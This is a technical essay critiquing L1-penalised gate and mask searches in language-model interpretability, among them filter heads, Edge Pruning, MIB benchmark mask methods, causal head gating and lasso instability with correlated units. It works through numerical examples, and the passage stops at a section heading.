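*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used an L1-penalised search to find out how Llama-70B, an 80-layer open model from Meta, picks an item from a list. A typical prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, then asks for the fruit.

An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token and draws information from the tokens whose keys match best. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that in certain heads the query at the last token encodes the condition, such as "is a fruit". To test this, they used a source prompt that asks for a fruit and a destination prompt that asks for a vehicle in a different list, which also contains a fruit. They copied the query from the source run into the destination run. If the query encodes the condition, the model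 should now choose the fruit in the second list. This target answer differs from the answers to both original prompts, which also differ from each other, so copying the source answer would fail the test.

Copying one head's query was often too weak to change the answer, because other heads worked against the change. They therefore put a gate on every head and fitted all the gates together:

query = gate × source query + (1 − gate) × destination query

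An open gate here means an intervention, and a closed gate leaves the head with the query from its normal run. The search looks for the smallest group of heads whose queries, moved together, redirect the model. Its loss is

−(logit of the target) + (average logit of the other items) + λ × (sum of the gates)

This objective maximises the target's lead over the other items in the list. The first two terms measure that lead in logits, so the penalty λ is also in logits. At λ = 0.02, opening a head's gate improves the objective if it adds more than about 0.02 to the lead, given the other open gates. The total penalty for the 79 heads in the final set is 79 × 0.02 = 1.58 logits. In the main test, moving their queries raised the target's logit by an average of 9.03.

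The loss keeps falling as the target's lead grows, even when the target is already far ahead. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead judged the sets by causality, which they define as the share of cases in which the target becomes the model's top choice among the items. They tried values of λ between 0 and 1, with source prompts in a multiple-choice format. Their appendix shows that causality on this one transfer test peaked at λ = 0.02, where the search kept 79 heads. Lower values let in heads that reduced causality, and higher values removed heads that contributed to it.

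They tuned λ on Llama-70B and used the same value for their other models. The strength of a 0.02-logit penalty depends on the spread of a model's logits, so the 42 heads they found in the smaller Gemma-9B are not good evidence that its mechanism is about half as large. The paper doesn't give the starting gate values or the cut-off, so anyone repeating the search would have to guess them. Fitting and testing also differ slightly. During fitting, every unselected head keeps its stored query from the destination run. During testing, only the selected heads have fixed queries, so the other heads' queries can change in response to the intervention.

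In the final test, on 512 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the set's causality was 86.3%. It was 83.6% when the task was to find a person by profession, but only 50.4% for nationality and 4.1% for rhyme. For sets of 79 heads, the joint search outperformed two simpler methods, one based on where each head attends and one on copying each head's query alone. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped the 79 heads from reading the list at the last token, accuracy on the original task fell from 100% to 22.5%. Blocking 79 random heads left it at 99.6%.

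It is unclear whether every head in the set is needed. The strongest raises the target's logit by 3.55 alone and the next by 1.35, but others on the published list have individual effects below 0.02, and a few of these are slightly negative. These heads may matter only in combination, or the search may have kept them unnecessarily. A related experiment makes the second explanation plausible. Sen Sharma and colleagues fitted finer gates to parts of each head, and the search kept some parts in late layers. Dropping everything from layer 52 upwards raised causality from 62.7% to 81.1%, so the mask with a low training loss was far from the best on the test.

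They repeated the head search on other list tasks. When the model had to say whether a type of item was present, the search returned 21 heads, but blocking them left accuracy at 98.6%. For counting, it returned 64 heads, and accuracy stayed at 89.8% when they were blocked. The search produced a short list in each case, whether or not the model depended on those heads. If the question comes before the list, copying the queries has almost no effect, and the evidence suggests that the model instead marks matching items as it reads them.

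### Pruning heads to reduce memorisation

A gate search can also serve a practical purpose, in which case it may not matter whether the remaining heads work as they did before. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, looked for heads that language models can do without, and asked whether deleting them makes the models recite less of their training text. Their loss is

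max(0, gated loss − original loss − log r) + λ × (sum of the sigmoid gates)

The two losses inside the bracket measure how well the models predict the next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so r is the factor by which perplexity can rise before the task term becomes positive and starts to penalize damage to the model.

Adding such a margin to the one-gate example shows what it changes. Let m be the allowed error:

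total = max(0, ½a(1 − g)² − m) + λg

With a = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and no margin, the best gate was 0.8. With a margin of m = 0.04, only the penalty acts at first, so the gate falls until the error reaches 0.04, at g = 0.6. Below that, the error rises at a rate of 0.2, twice the rate at which the penalty falls, so the gate stops. Halving λ still gives 0.6, whereas without the margin the gate would move to 0.9. Over a wide range of λ, the margin determines where the gate ends up, and λ mainly determines how fast it gets there. This makes the result easier to explain, because readers can interpret "at most 2% higher perplexity" more easily than a value of λ. With many gates, however, the task term is the same for any two sets inside the margin, so it can't be used to choose between them.

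Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro set r to 1.00, so log r is zero and there is no allowance for damage. The task term then differs from an ordinary loss only in that a gated model gets no credit for beating the original. Once the gated model matches the original, only the penalty acts and more heads close. The last step of the procedure, however, favours masks that outperform the original. Out of the 1,000 masks that occur during a run, they keep the one with the lowest loss relative to the original model, measured on a batch of eight sequences. This rule also favours masks that happened to be measured on a favourable batch.

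The gates are strictly on or off, with a cut-off at σ(α) = 0.5 and a straight-through gradient. Each α starts at 5, the learning rate is 0.01 and λ is 0.0001, so every head stays on for about the first 500 steps, half of the run. During that time the gated model is identical to the original, so the bracket is exactly zero. Whether the task term affects the gates then depends on how the software defines the slope of the maximum at its corner. With a margin above zero, the task term would be flat however the software defines that slope, so all the gates would receive the same push and reach the cut-off together. Random gates avoid this problem. At α = 5 each one is off in 0.7% of passes, or about 8 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL at any moment, so the task error carries some information from the start.

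In GPT-2-XL, the selected mask removed 729 heads and kept 471. Perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text fell from 10.08 to 9.16. To measure memorisation, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro gave the model the first 32 tokens of a known training passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The original model did so for 5,540 passages and the pruned one for 473. Removing 729 random heads reduced the count to 330, but it also raised perplexity to 146.82, and a model that predicts text so poorly can't reproduce passages exactly. A second search on a different benchmark kept 642 heads. The paper reports exactly the same counts for random removal in both searches, although the second removed fewer heads, so one of the two rows is probably a mistake.

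Lower perplexity is welcome when the goal is to reduce memorisation. It would be a warning sign if the goal were to explain how GPT-2-XL predicts text, because the 471 heads, with the rest replaced by zeros, are doing something the full model doesn't do.

### From heads to edges

In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues put a hard concrete gate on every edge and took the replacement values from a partner prompt. The objective is the KL divergence from the full model. Edge gates alone had trouble reaching very small sets, so they added a gate for each component. An edge counts as open only if its own gate and its source component's gate are both open.

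They don't choose a fixed λ. If s is the fraction of edges removed so far and t is a target, the penalty is

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

While gradient descent adjusts the gates to lower the loss, the program adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the penalty for keeping edges grows while too many remain. For GPT-2 small, the target fraction of edges to remove rises from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs tend to end slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final target above 1, which would mean removing more than all of the edges. After training, the program searches for the cut-off, usually between 0.2 and 0.8, that keeps the same fraction of edges as the average gate value. The researcher controls the circuit's size through the target, so that size isn't a discovery about the model.

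In 2024, Edge Pruning's results were a clear advance. On IOI with 30 templates, its circuit with 98.8% of the edges removed matched the full model as well as an ACDC circuit with 96.8% removed, which kept more than twice as many edges. At 96.6% removed, with 200 prompts, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes, while ACDC took more than five hours to reach 0.92. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient method that estimates the effect of each edge separately, took 21 seconds but reached only 3.47. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuit in two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs.

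Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, on true-or-false logic expressions. With a plain instruction as the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79.25% accuracy, against 82% for the full model. With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, against 89.25%. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. The accuracies are close, but the first circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the expressions and the second on 91%. With only two possible answers, each disagreement either loses a correct answer or gains one, so the losses and gains can offset each other and leave accuracy almost unchanged.

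### Mask searches in the MIB benchmark

MIB scores a selection method on a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. At each size it computes

f = (score of circuit − score with everything replaced) ÷ (score of full model − score with everything replaced)

The score is the logit difference, and f is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for a circuit that matches the model. Mueller and colleagues compute two metrics from the curve of f against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best, and values of f above or below 1 both increase the distance.

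The original comparison tested one mask method, Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), against attribution methods. UGS fits edge gates to preserve the model's behaviour under a sparsity penalty. EAP uses the slope of the score at one point to estimate the effect of changing each edge, and the two EAP-IG variants average the slope over several points. The first three columns of the table give CMD. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks a true edge above a false one in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

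| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

UGS was competitive on IOI but clearly worse on multiple choice, which was surprising because a joint search accounts for interactions that EAP ignores. It also needed too much memory for the larger models. UGS did relatively worse on CPR than on CMD, which Mueller and colleagues expected because its objective is to preserve the model's behaviour, not to find helpful components. Overall, they ranked EAP-IG with inputs first.

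Later results changed the ranking of methods. In a shared task that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) organised around MIB, three teams entered eight methods, and the gains in finding circuits came from combining several methods and from regularisation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) improves attribution with a correction that uses the curvature of the score as well as its slope. The correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings. The same paper explains that the evaluation uses one list of edge scores to build CPR circuits from the edges with the highest values and CMD circuits from those with the largest magnitudes, whether helpful or harmful.

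The largest improvement came from a mask method with no sparsity penalty. At each training step, Arora and colleagues draw a random budget k and shift all the gate logits by the same amount until the gates sum to k. They then minimize only the task loss. Over many budgets, the components that matter most when few gates can stay open come to rank highest, and a researcher can take a set of any size from this ranking. The method leads MIB's official leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

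A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so an average of 5.6 is possible only if many of the circuits have several times the full model's logit difference. Even the runner-up's logit difference must exceed the model's at some sizes. This is expected, because Arora and colleagues train their masks to maximise the logit difference. They list CPR's lack of an upper limit as a flaw. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows the same overshoot for IOI in GPT-2. Its method also learns a ranking without an L1 penalty, but it looks for sets whose replacement does the most damage. On MIB's public test data, it had a better CMD than the circuits that Arora and colleagues released.

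Joint mask searches can therefore beat attribution methods on MIB, but the leading ones control the size of the set directly instead of penalizing each gate. Arora and colleagues tested a simple L1 mask, and it scored significantly lower than their method on the public test data.

### Reading a curve of size against score

A λ sweep produces a curve of task score against number of components. The curve usually rises steeply and then levels off, but the bend does not necessarily show the size of the circuit.

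The bend can appear even when there is no special size. Suppose k heads recover a share k/(k + 10) of the score, so that 10 heads give 50%, 40 give 80% and 90 give 90%. Each extra head adds a little less than the one before, and nothing separates the heads that belong from those that don't. A common rule places the bend where the curve is furthest above a straight line between its two ends. For a plot that runs from 0 to K heads, this is at

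k = √(10 × (K + 10)) − 10

The bend in the curve moves with the range of the plot, even when the heads and their effects stay the same. It is at about 14 heads if the plot stops at 50, at 29 if it stops at 144, and at 90 if it stops at 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, the curve becomes S-shaped and levels off most sharply near 37 heads, whatever the range of the plot.

The position of the bend also depends on the score. Accuracy stops rising once the right answer is ahead on nearly every prompt, while the logit difference can keep growing. For the same sets, the accuracy curve therefore tends to flatten at a smaller size than the logit difference curve. More varied prompts or a harsher replacement value often push the bend towards larger sets.

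The points on the curve also come from separate fits, so the set at a lower λ may not contain the set at a higher one. Going from 20 to 30 components may replace half of the first 20. Each point shows the best set that one run found at that size, and a better search could raise it. Repeating the fit with other seeds would show whether a dip or sudden jump comes from a single bad run.

If f rises above 1 and later comes back down, the sets in between outperform the model, and the peak marks the size at which the search has left out the most harmful components relative to helpful ones. The area under such a curve can hide this problem, because sizes with f above 1 offset sizes with f below 1. It can also hide how small circuits perform. On MIB's linear scale, sizes from 50% to 100% of the edges carry half of the weight, and all sizes up to 1% together carry less than a hundredth. A random ranking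 gets a CPR of about 0.25 just because its largest circuits contain nearly the whole model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-1.7B in which a curve that rises late and overshoots gets a better CPR and CMD than one that is already high at small sizes. Like Arora and colleagues, they recommend scores on a logarithmic scale, which give small circuits more weight.

Researchers who need a single set can choose a tolerance before the sweep. For example, they could select the smallest set found whose score on validation prompts is within 5% of the full model's, above or below. The 5% is arbitrary, but readers can see it, and they can apply a different tolerance if the paper includes the whole curve.

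## Separating the pull of the penalty from the pull of the task

A gate moves under the sum of two gradients, one from the task error and one from the penalty, and its final value does not show how much each contributed. A closed gate therefore does not by itself show that the task doesn't use the component, though researchers often read it that way. If a component has no effect on the task, the task gradient on its gate is zero, and the penalty alone determines where the gate ends.

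### One gate value, several causes

In a search with an L1 penalty, three kinds of component end with their gates at zero. An idle component's gate closes because only the penalty acts on it. A harmful component's gate closes because the task gradient and the penalty gradient both push it toward zero. The third kind helps with the task, but by less than λ per unit of gate, so the penalty outweighs its benefit. Deleting the idle component would leave performance unchanged, deleting the harmful one would improve it, and deleting the weak helper would slightly reduce it, but the final mask is zero for all three.

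Dropping the penalty creates the opposite problem. Without it, only noise between batches of prompts moves an idle component's gate. If every gate starts nearly open, the idle gate ends nearly open too and looks the same as the gate of a component the task needs. Nam and colleagues designed causal head gating to deal with this problem. They call the needed component's open gate "causal" and the idle component's open gate "incidental".

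### Two fits with opposite penalties

Causal head gating fits the gates of all attention heads in three stages. The first stage has no penalty and lowers only the task error, which is the negative log-likelihood of the correct text. Training then continues separately on two copies of the fitted gates, with a penalty that pushes gates closed in one copy and open in the other. Nam and colleagues write G⁻ for a gate's value after the closing fit and G⁺ for its value after the opening fit. Both fits start from the same gates because fits with different starting points could settle on different sets of heads for reasons that have little to do with the penalty.

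An idle head's gate follows the penalty, so it ends open in one fit and closed in the other. A head that the task needs should stay open in both, and a harmful head should stay closed in both. This gives three labels, each with a score between 0 and 1:

| Label | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Predicted effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ | performance falls |
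| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | no change |

The text of the May 2025 preprint gives a different formula for irrelevance, G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), but only the table's formula fits the definition. A perfectly idle head has G⁺ = 1 and G⁻ = 0, so it scores 1 on the table's formula and 0 on the text's.

The other formula measures how far a gate closes when the penalty pushes it open and opens when the penalty pushes it closed. This can't happen with a single gate and an exact fit, because a larger reward for opening never lowers the gate's optimal value. It can happen when many gates interact or when a fit has not converged. The three scores in the table add up to 1 + G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), so a total clearly above 1 identifies a head whose gate behaves this way.

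Anyone who reuses the method should also check its sign conventions. In PyPI's *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, the documentation of a Python package for running the method, a positive penalty pushes gates closed, the opposite of what it does in the preprint. The package's table of labels also swaps two patterns, listing heads that end open in one fit and closed in the other as interfering, and heads that end closed in both as irrelevant. Someone using that table to delete harmful heads would delete the idle ones instead.

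### Four heads

A small example shows how the labels depend on λ. A head's task slope is the rate at which the task error falls as its gate opens. In this example, the slope is constant and the penalty is a plain L1 penalty on the gate. The net pull on the gate is the slope minus λ in the closing fit and the slope plus λ in the opening fit. The gate opens fully if the net pull is positive and closes if it is negative.

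| Task slope | Closing fit, λ = 0.05 | Opening fit, λ = 0.05 | Label at λ = 0.05 | Label at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.45 | +0.55 | facilitating | facilitating |
| −0.3 | −0.35 | −0.25 | interfering | interfering |
| 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.08 | irrelevant | facilitating |

The closing fit alone would leave only the first head's gate open, so the other three heads would get the same result. Adding the opening fit distinguishes the harmful head, but the idle head and the weak helper still share a label. Lowering λ to 0.01 changes the weak helper's label. Raising λ to 0.4 makes the harmful head count as irrelevant, because its gate opens in the opening fit when −0.3 + λ is positive. At λ = 0.6, all four heads count as irrelevant.

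If slopes are constant, a head is "irrelevant" when its slope lies between −λ and +λ. Fitting with opposite penalties shows the direction of any effect larger than λ. The number of irrelevant heads depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ, so a paper that reports this number should also report λ. Repeating both fits at a fifth of the original λ would show which labels change.

Shrinkage makes the scores depend on λ too. For the component with a = 0.12 in the one-gate example, halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the facilitation score from 0.17 to 0.58, past a cut-off of 0.5.

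The threshold is different for Nam and colleagues because their "L1" term penalises the clipped logit of the gate. The task's pull on the logit is the slope times g(1 − g), which is at most a quarter of the slope, while the penalty's pull is λ. The closing fit can therefore hold a gate open only if the slope is more than 4λ. The head with a slope of 0.03 would need a λ below 0.0075 to stay open, so it would close at λ = 0.01, where the plain L1 penalty kept it. At λ = 0.05, the head with a slope of 0.5 settles at a gate of about 0.89. If its gate ever fell below 0.11, the penalty's pull would exceed the task's and close the gate completely, so the closing fit has to start with the useful gates open.

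Clipping also removes the penalty's gradient beyond the limits. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses causal head gating with limits of −4 and 4, so the penalty stops acting on gates above 0.982 or below 0.018. An idle head whose logit started at 5, as logits do in the search for heads to prune against memorisation, would stay open in both fits and count as facilitating. The starting logits therefore need to lie inside the limits.

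### A redundant pair

All of this treats a head's slope as a property of the head. When two heads can do the same job, as in the two-route model, each one's slope depends on the other's gate. Suppose that the task error for heads A and B is

0.5 × (1 − g_A) × (1 − g_B)

The error is zero when either gate is fully open. The slope for A is 0.5 × (1 − g_B), which is zero while B is fully open, and the slope for B is likewise zero while A is fully open. If both gates start at 1, they therefore stay there during the stage without a penalty.

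In the closing fit with λ = 0.05, both gates fall at first. When both reach 0.9, each slope has risen to 0.05, which balances the penalty, but the balance is unstable. If A's gate is at 0.91 and B's is at 0.89, the slope is 0.055 for A and 0.045 for B, so A's gate opens again while B's keeps closing. The fit ends with A at 1 and B at 0.

A then counts as facilitating and B as irrelevant. A tiny difference in the starting gates or in the order of the prompts would reverse the labels. Lowering λ does not help, because the fit keeps one head and drops the other at any λ between 0 and 0.5. Neither label describes what its head does, because the two heads are interchangeable. Language models contain heads like these, such as the Name Movers and their backups in GPT-2 small.

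### Results on four Llama models

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models: one with 8 billion parameters, one with 1 billion, and two with 3 billion, one of which was instruction-tuned. The tasks were mathematical problems from OpenMathInstruct2, syntax questions from BIG-Bench, and commonsense questions from CommonsenseQA. They ran every combination of model and task with ten random seeds.

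To check the labels, they started from the G⁺ mask, ranked the heads by each score, and compared the log-probability of the correct text with the top heads (up to 50) on and off. Removing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, removing irrelevant heads barely changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it until none were left. The scores therefore predict the direction of the effect, at least for the heads at the top of each ranking. But this check doesn't distinguish a head that does nothing from a redundant one, because the G⁺ mask keeps both A and B on, and removing B has no effect while A remains.

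On syntax and commonsense questions, 63.0% and 64.6% of heads, respectively, had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5, while 25.6% and 27.4% had a facilitation score that high. Even the smallest model has 512 heads, so the 50 heads checked were a small share of those labeled irrelevant. On mathematics, 52.6% of heads were facilitating and 39.0% were irrelevant. Nam and colleagues suggest that multi-step problems need more of the network.

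Answer length may also explain part of this difference. The task term in their formula is the log-probability of the whole target text, summed over its tokens. A worked solution has many more tokens than a one-word answer, so a head that helps a little with each token can have a large total slope. The scale in their plots of the removal check extends down to −150 for mathematics but only to −3 for the other two tasks. If λ was the same for all three tasks, the penalty was much weaker relative to the task term on mathematics. Averaging the error over tokens, or sweeping λ for each task, would show how much of the difference remains.

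They also report that the scores of different models correlate at 99.2% on average, over 54 comparisons. The models have different numbers of heads, so most of these comparisons can't match one head with another and presumably use the distributions of scores instead. Two sorted lists of numbers nearly always correlate strongly, so 99.2% is less impressive than it looks.

The labels of individual heads changed a lot between seeds. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads had a facilitation or interference score of at least 0.5 in at least one seed. The table shows the range over the four models.

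| Task | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every seed | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% |

More seeds can only raise the "at least one" figures and lower the "every seed" figures, so it helps to compare both with what identical and random selection would give. On syntax, about 25.6% of heads are facilitating in an average fit. If every fit selected the same heads, both figures would be 25.6%. If each fit selected heads at random, 95% of heads would be facilitating in at least one of ten seeds and almost none in all ten. The observed figures, roughly 70% and 1%, are much closer to random selection. For mathematics, random selection would give more than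 99% in at least one seed and about 0.2% in every seed, so the observed 18 to 38% in every seed is evidence of a stable core.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads that suffice for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The redundant pair behaves this way, and other methods have also found alternative circuits. Some of the variation could also come from gates that were still changing when a run ended. A single fit can't distinguish these explanations. The PyPI package fits ten masks by default, and its example code uses a penalty weight of 0.15, with 500 updates without a penalty and 500 with one.

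As a further check, Nam and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, in which a researcher copies one head's output from one prompt into the run on another and measures how the answer changes. They tested the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks. In the first, each prompt gave ten examples of a simple mapping, such as a word and its antonym. They shuffled the example answers, then looked for heads whose outputs from the unshuffled prompt restored the model's performance. In the second, the model had to continue abstract patterns such as ABA. In both sets, heads that mattered under mediation had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. Each head's score was its maximum over 10 or 20 fits, because a head in one of several sufficient sets can look irrelevant in any one fit. The agreement shows that the method rarely misses the heads that mediation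 finds. It doesn't show that a high score is good evidence on its own, because many heads reach a high maximum over that many fits.

### Heads that interfere

The seed results leave open whether interfering heads are a stable category, because more than half of all heads interfere with syntax in at least one seed but hardly any do in every seed. Independently, Han et al. (2025) found in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* that suppressing heads outside the group a task depends on can improve performance. A head whose suppression helps in this way is harmful only in combination with the heads that stay on, and it could play a different role in another selection.

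The label also depends on which answer is used as the target. Ren and colleagues wanted to find the heads behind confident wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They grouped a model's answers by correctness and confidence, then fitted gates separately for each group, with the model's own answer as the target. A facilitating head in the confident-error group therefore supports the wrong answer. If the right answer were the target, the same head might be labelled interfering.

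Their results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, don't support this. When they removed all the heads that facilitated confident errors from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from about 60% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Removing the same number of heads at random gave 21%, so the drop may only reflect how many heads were removed. Either way, the labels had not isolated heads that serve only wrong answers. Their final mask typically removes only six to eight heads, with accuracy at 61%.

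The same experiment shows how a mistaken label can spread. Ren and colleagues first describe interfering heads as those that close even under pressure to stay open, which matches the original definition. But their rule gives the label to heads that end open in one fit and closed in the other. That is the pattern of an irrelevant head, and the same swap appears in the PyPI table. Removing the heads with this label cut accuracy on the group of confident correct answers to 43%. Removing harmful heads should have raised accuracy, and removing irrelevant ones should have left it unchanged, so the result fits neither reading of the label.

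One possible reason is that they typically fitted the gates on fewer than 50 questions, and heads that those questions don't need may matter for others. Their text and formula also give opposite signs of λ for closing gates. They average the penalty over all heads, so in a model with 1,024 heads, a λ of 0.1 pulls on each logit with a strength of only about 0.0001.

### Contrastive gates

Even a reliable facilitating label doesn't show which part of a task a head contributes to. A model given ten pairs of words and their opposites has to infer that the task is to produce antonyms, and then produce one. A set of facilitating heads mixes those that contribute to the first step with those that contribute to the second.

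Nam and colleagues try to separate them with two versions of the same task. One version gives ten examples, and the other gives a written instruction and a single example. They fit one mask to keep performance on one version and destroy it on the other:

loss = (loss on the version to keep) − (loss on the version to forget)

The fit should close heads that only the forgotten version needs and leave open those that both versions need, because closing the shared heads would harm the version to keep. As printed, both losses include the same penalty on the gates, so subtracting one from the other cancels it, and the program presumably adds the penalty separately. The loss on the forgotten version has no upper limit, so the fit also rewards any change that makes the model fail on that prompt format, whether or not it disables the step of interest.

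They tested this on the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model with six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. They fitted each mask on five tasks and tested it on the sixth. When they fitted the mask to make the model forget the version with examples, accuracy on that version of the sixth task dropped to zero. Making it forget the instruction version had a similar effect. The heads closed for five tasks therefore also mattered for the sixth, which is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to particular words.

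The masks preserved the other version of the task less consistently. Masks that removed learning from examples preserved accuracy with instructions on three of the six tasks, and masks that removed instruction following preserved accuracy with examples on four. On the singular-to-plural task, removing instruction following reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0% and accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. Removing learning from examples reduced accuracy with examples from 98% to 0%, but it also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The heads that this second mask turned off must include some that the model also needs to follow instructions on that task. The instruction prompts also contained one example, which may account for part of the overlap.

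## Why L1 picks arbitrarily among correlated components

In the redundant pair of heads, a tiny difference between the gates' starting values decided which head the search kept. Sparse regression has a similar problem whenever the activations of two components rise and fall together. Statisticians have worked out when L1-penalised linear regression, known as the lasso, gives a single answer and when that answer is the right one. These results apply to published lists of neurons, including a recent list of those that supposedly make language models hallucinate.

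### Two interchangeable units

Suppose two units do the same job and their contributions add up, so the task loss depends only on the sum of their gates. With λ = 0.1, the search minimises

½(1 − g₁ − g₂)² + 0.1 × (g₁ + g₂)

Any gates that sum to 0.9 give the lowest value, 0.095, so the splits (0.9, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.2, 0.7) are equally good.

The algorithm therefore determines the split. Gradient descent moves both gates by the same amount at every step, so their difference stays the same. From (1, 1) it ends at (0.45, 0.45), and from (1, 0.8) it ends at (0.55, 0.35). Coordinate descent, which many lasso programs use, adjusts one gate at a time. Starting with both gates at 0, it raises the first one it visits to 0.9. Opening the other gate would then reduce the task loss exactly as fast as it increased the penalty, so that gate stays at 0. Visiting the gates in the opposite order selects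 the other unit.

Rounding makes these differences worse. With a cut-off of 0.5, it keeps only the first unit for the splits (0.9, 0) and (0.55, 0.35). For (0.45, 0.45) it drops both units, which raises the task loss from 0.005 to 0.5.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause much the same trouble. Let the second unit have 0.9 times the effect of the first, so the task loss is ½(1 − g₁ − 0.9g₂)². Each unit of effect adds 0.1 to the penalty through the first gate and 0.111 through the second, so the total loss is lowest at g₁ = 0.9 and g₂ = 0. The L1 penalty drops the second unit, although using only that unit would give a total loss of 0.105, compared with 0.095 for using only the first. If the second unit has 0.99 times the first's effect, its gate is still zero, and the difference in total loss is only 0.001. A zero can therefore mean that a component contributes nothing, or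 that it is very slightly worse than another.

In a regression, L1 also favours neurons with larger recorded activations. A neuron with values twice as large as another's needs half the weight to make the same prediction, so it incurs half the penalty. Researchers usually prevent this by rescaling all activations to a common spread before fitting.

### Sharing the weight

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed in 2005, adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty. In the two-unit example, the extra term is

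(μ/2) × (g₁² + g₂²)

When the gates have a fixed sum, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are equal. It is 0.81 for (0.9, 0) and 0.405 for (0.45, 0.45). The table compares the best gates with and without this term, using μ = 0.1.

| Effect of second unit, relative to first | L1 alone | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any split of 0.9 | 0.43 and 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.52 and 0.37 |
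| 0.5 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.82 and 0 |

The elastic net can still drop the second unit, but only if its relative effect is below λ(1 + μ)/(λ + μ), which is 0.55 here. L1 alone drops it at any relative effect below 1. Tibshirani (2012) explains in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* that the elastic net has a unique solution for any μ above zero. As μ shrinks towards zero, this solution almost always approaches the lasso solution whose entries have the smallest sum of squares, which in the first row is (0.45, 0.45).

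The elastic net selects a larger set with smaller gates than L1 alone, and it adds a second setting to choose. A set that keeps both correlated units isn't minimal, because either could be removed. The elastic net suits a researcher who wants to know which components carry some information, but not one who wants as few components as possible.

### A unique solution can still be unstable

Tibshirani shows that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. When there are infinitely many, they all make the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute weights, but they can use different variables. In his example, with five observations and ten predictors, one algorithm gave non-zero weights to variables 1 to 4 and another only to variables 1 to 3.

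The solution is unique if the predictors are in general position. If each predictor is treated as a point with one coordinate per observation, general position means that no two points coincide, no line passes through three of them, no plane passes through four, and so on, even after flipping the signs of some points. Two identical neurons violate this condition. Predictors from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one, even if they far outnumber the observations. The same result holds for L1-penalised logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label. In both cases, the solution has no more non-zero weights than there are observations, so a regression on 500 examples can't select more than 500 neurons, even if the model uses more.

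Neuron activations are close to continuous, so exact ties between them should be rare. This is less clear for SAE features, because most of them are exactly zero on most prompts. The theorem doesn't cover gate searches, because a network's error isn't necessarily a convex function of its gates.

Even when the lasso solution is unique for one sample of prompts, another sample can select entirely different neurons. Suppose two neurons, A and B, have standardized activations with a correlation of 0.98. In one sample, A has a covariance of 0.60 with the label and B has 0.58. With λ = 0.1, the unique lasso solution gives A a weight of 0.60 − 0.1 = 0.5. B's remaining covariance is 0.58 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.09, which is below λ, so B gets zero. If another sample reverses the two covariances, B gets 0.5 and A gets zero. With 100 prompts, chance typically shifts the difference between the covariances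 by about 0.02, enough to cause this reversal.

*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that the lasso tends to choose only one feature from a highly correlated group, and describes the choice as random. Selecting the same neurons every time the optimiser runs on the same data is therefore weak evidence that those neurons are special. They also need to be selected when the data changes.

### When the lasso finds the right variables

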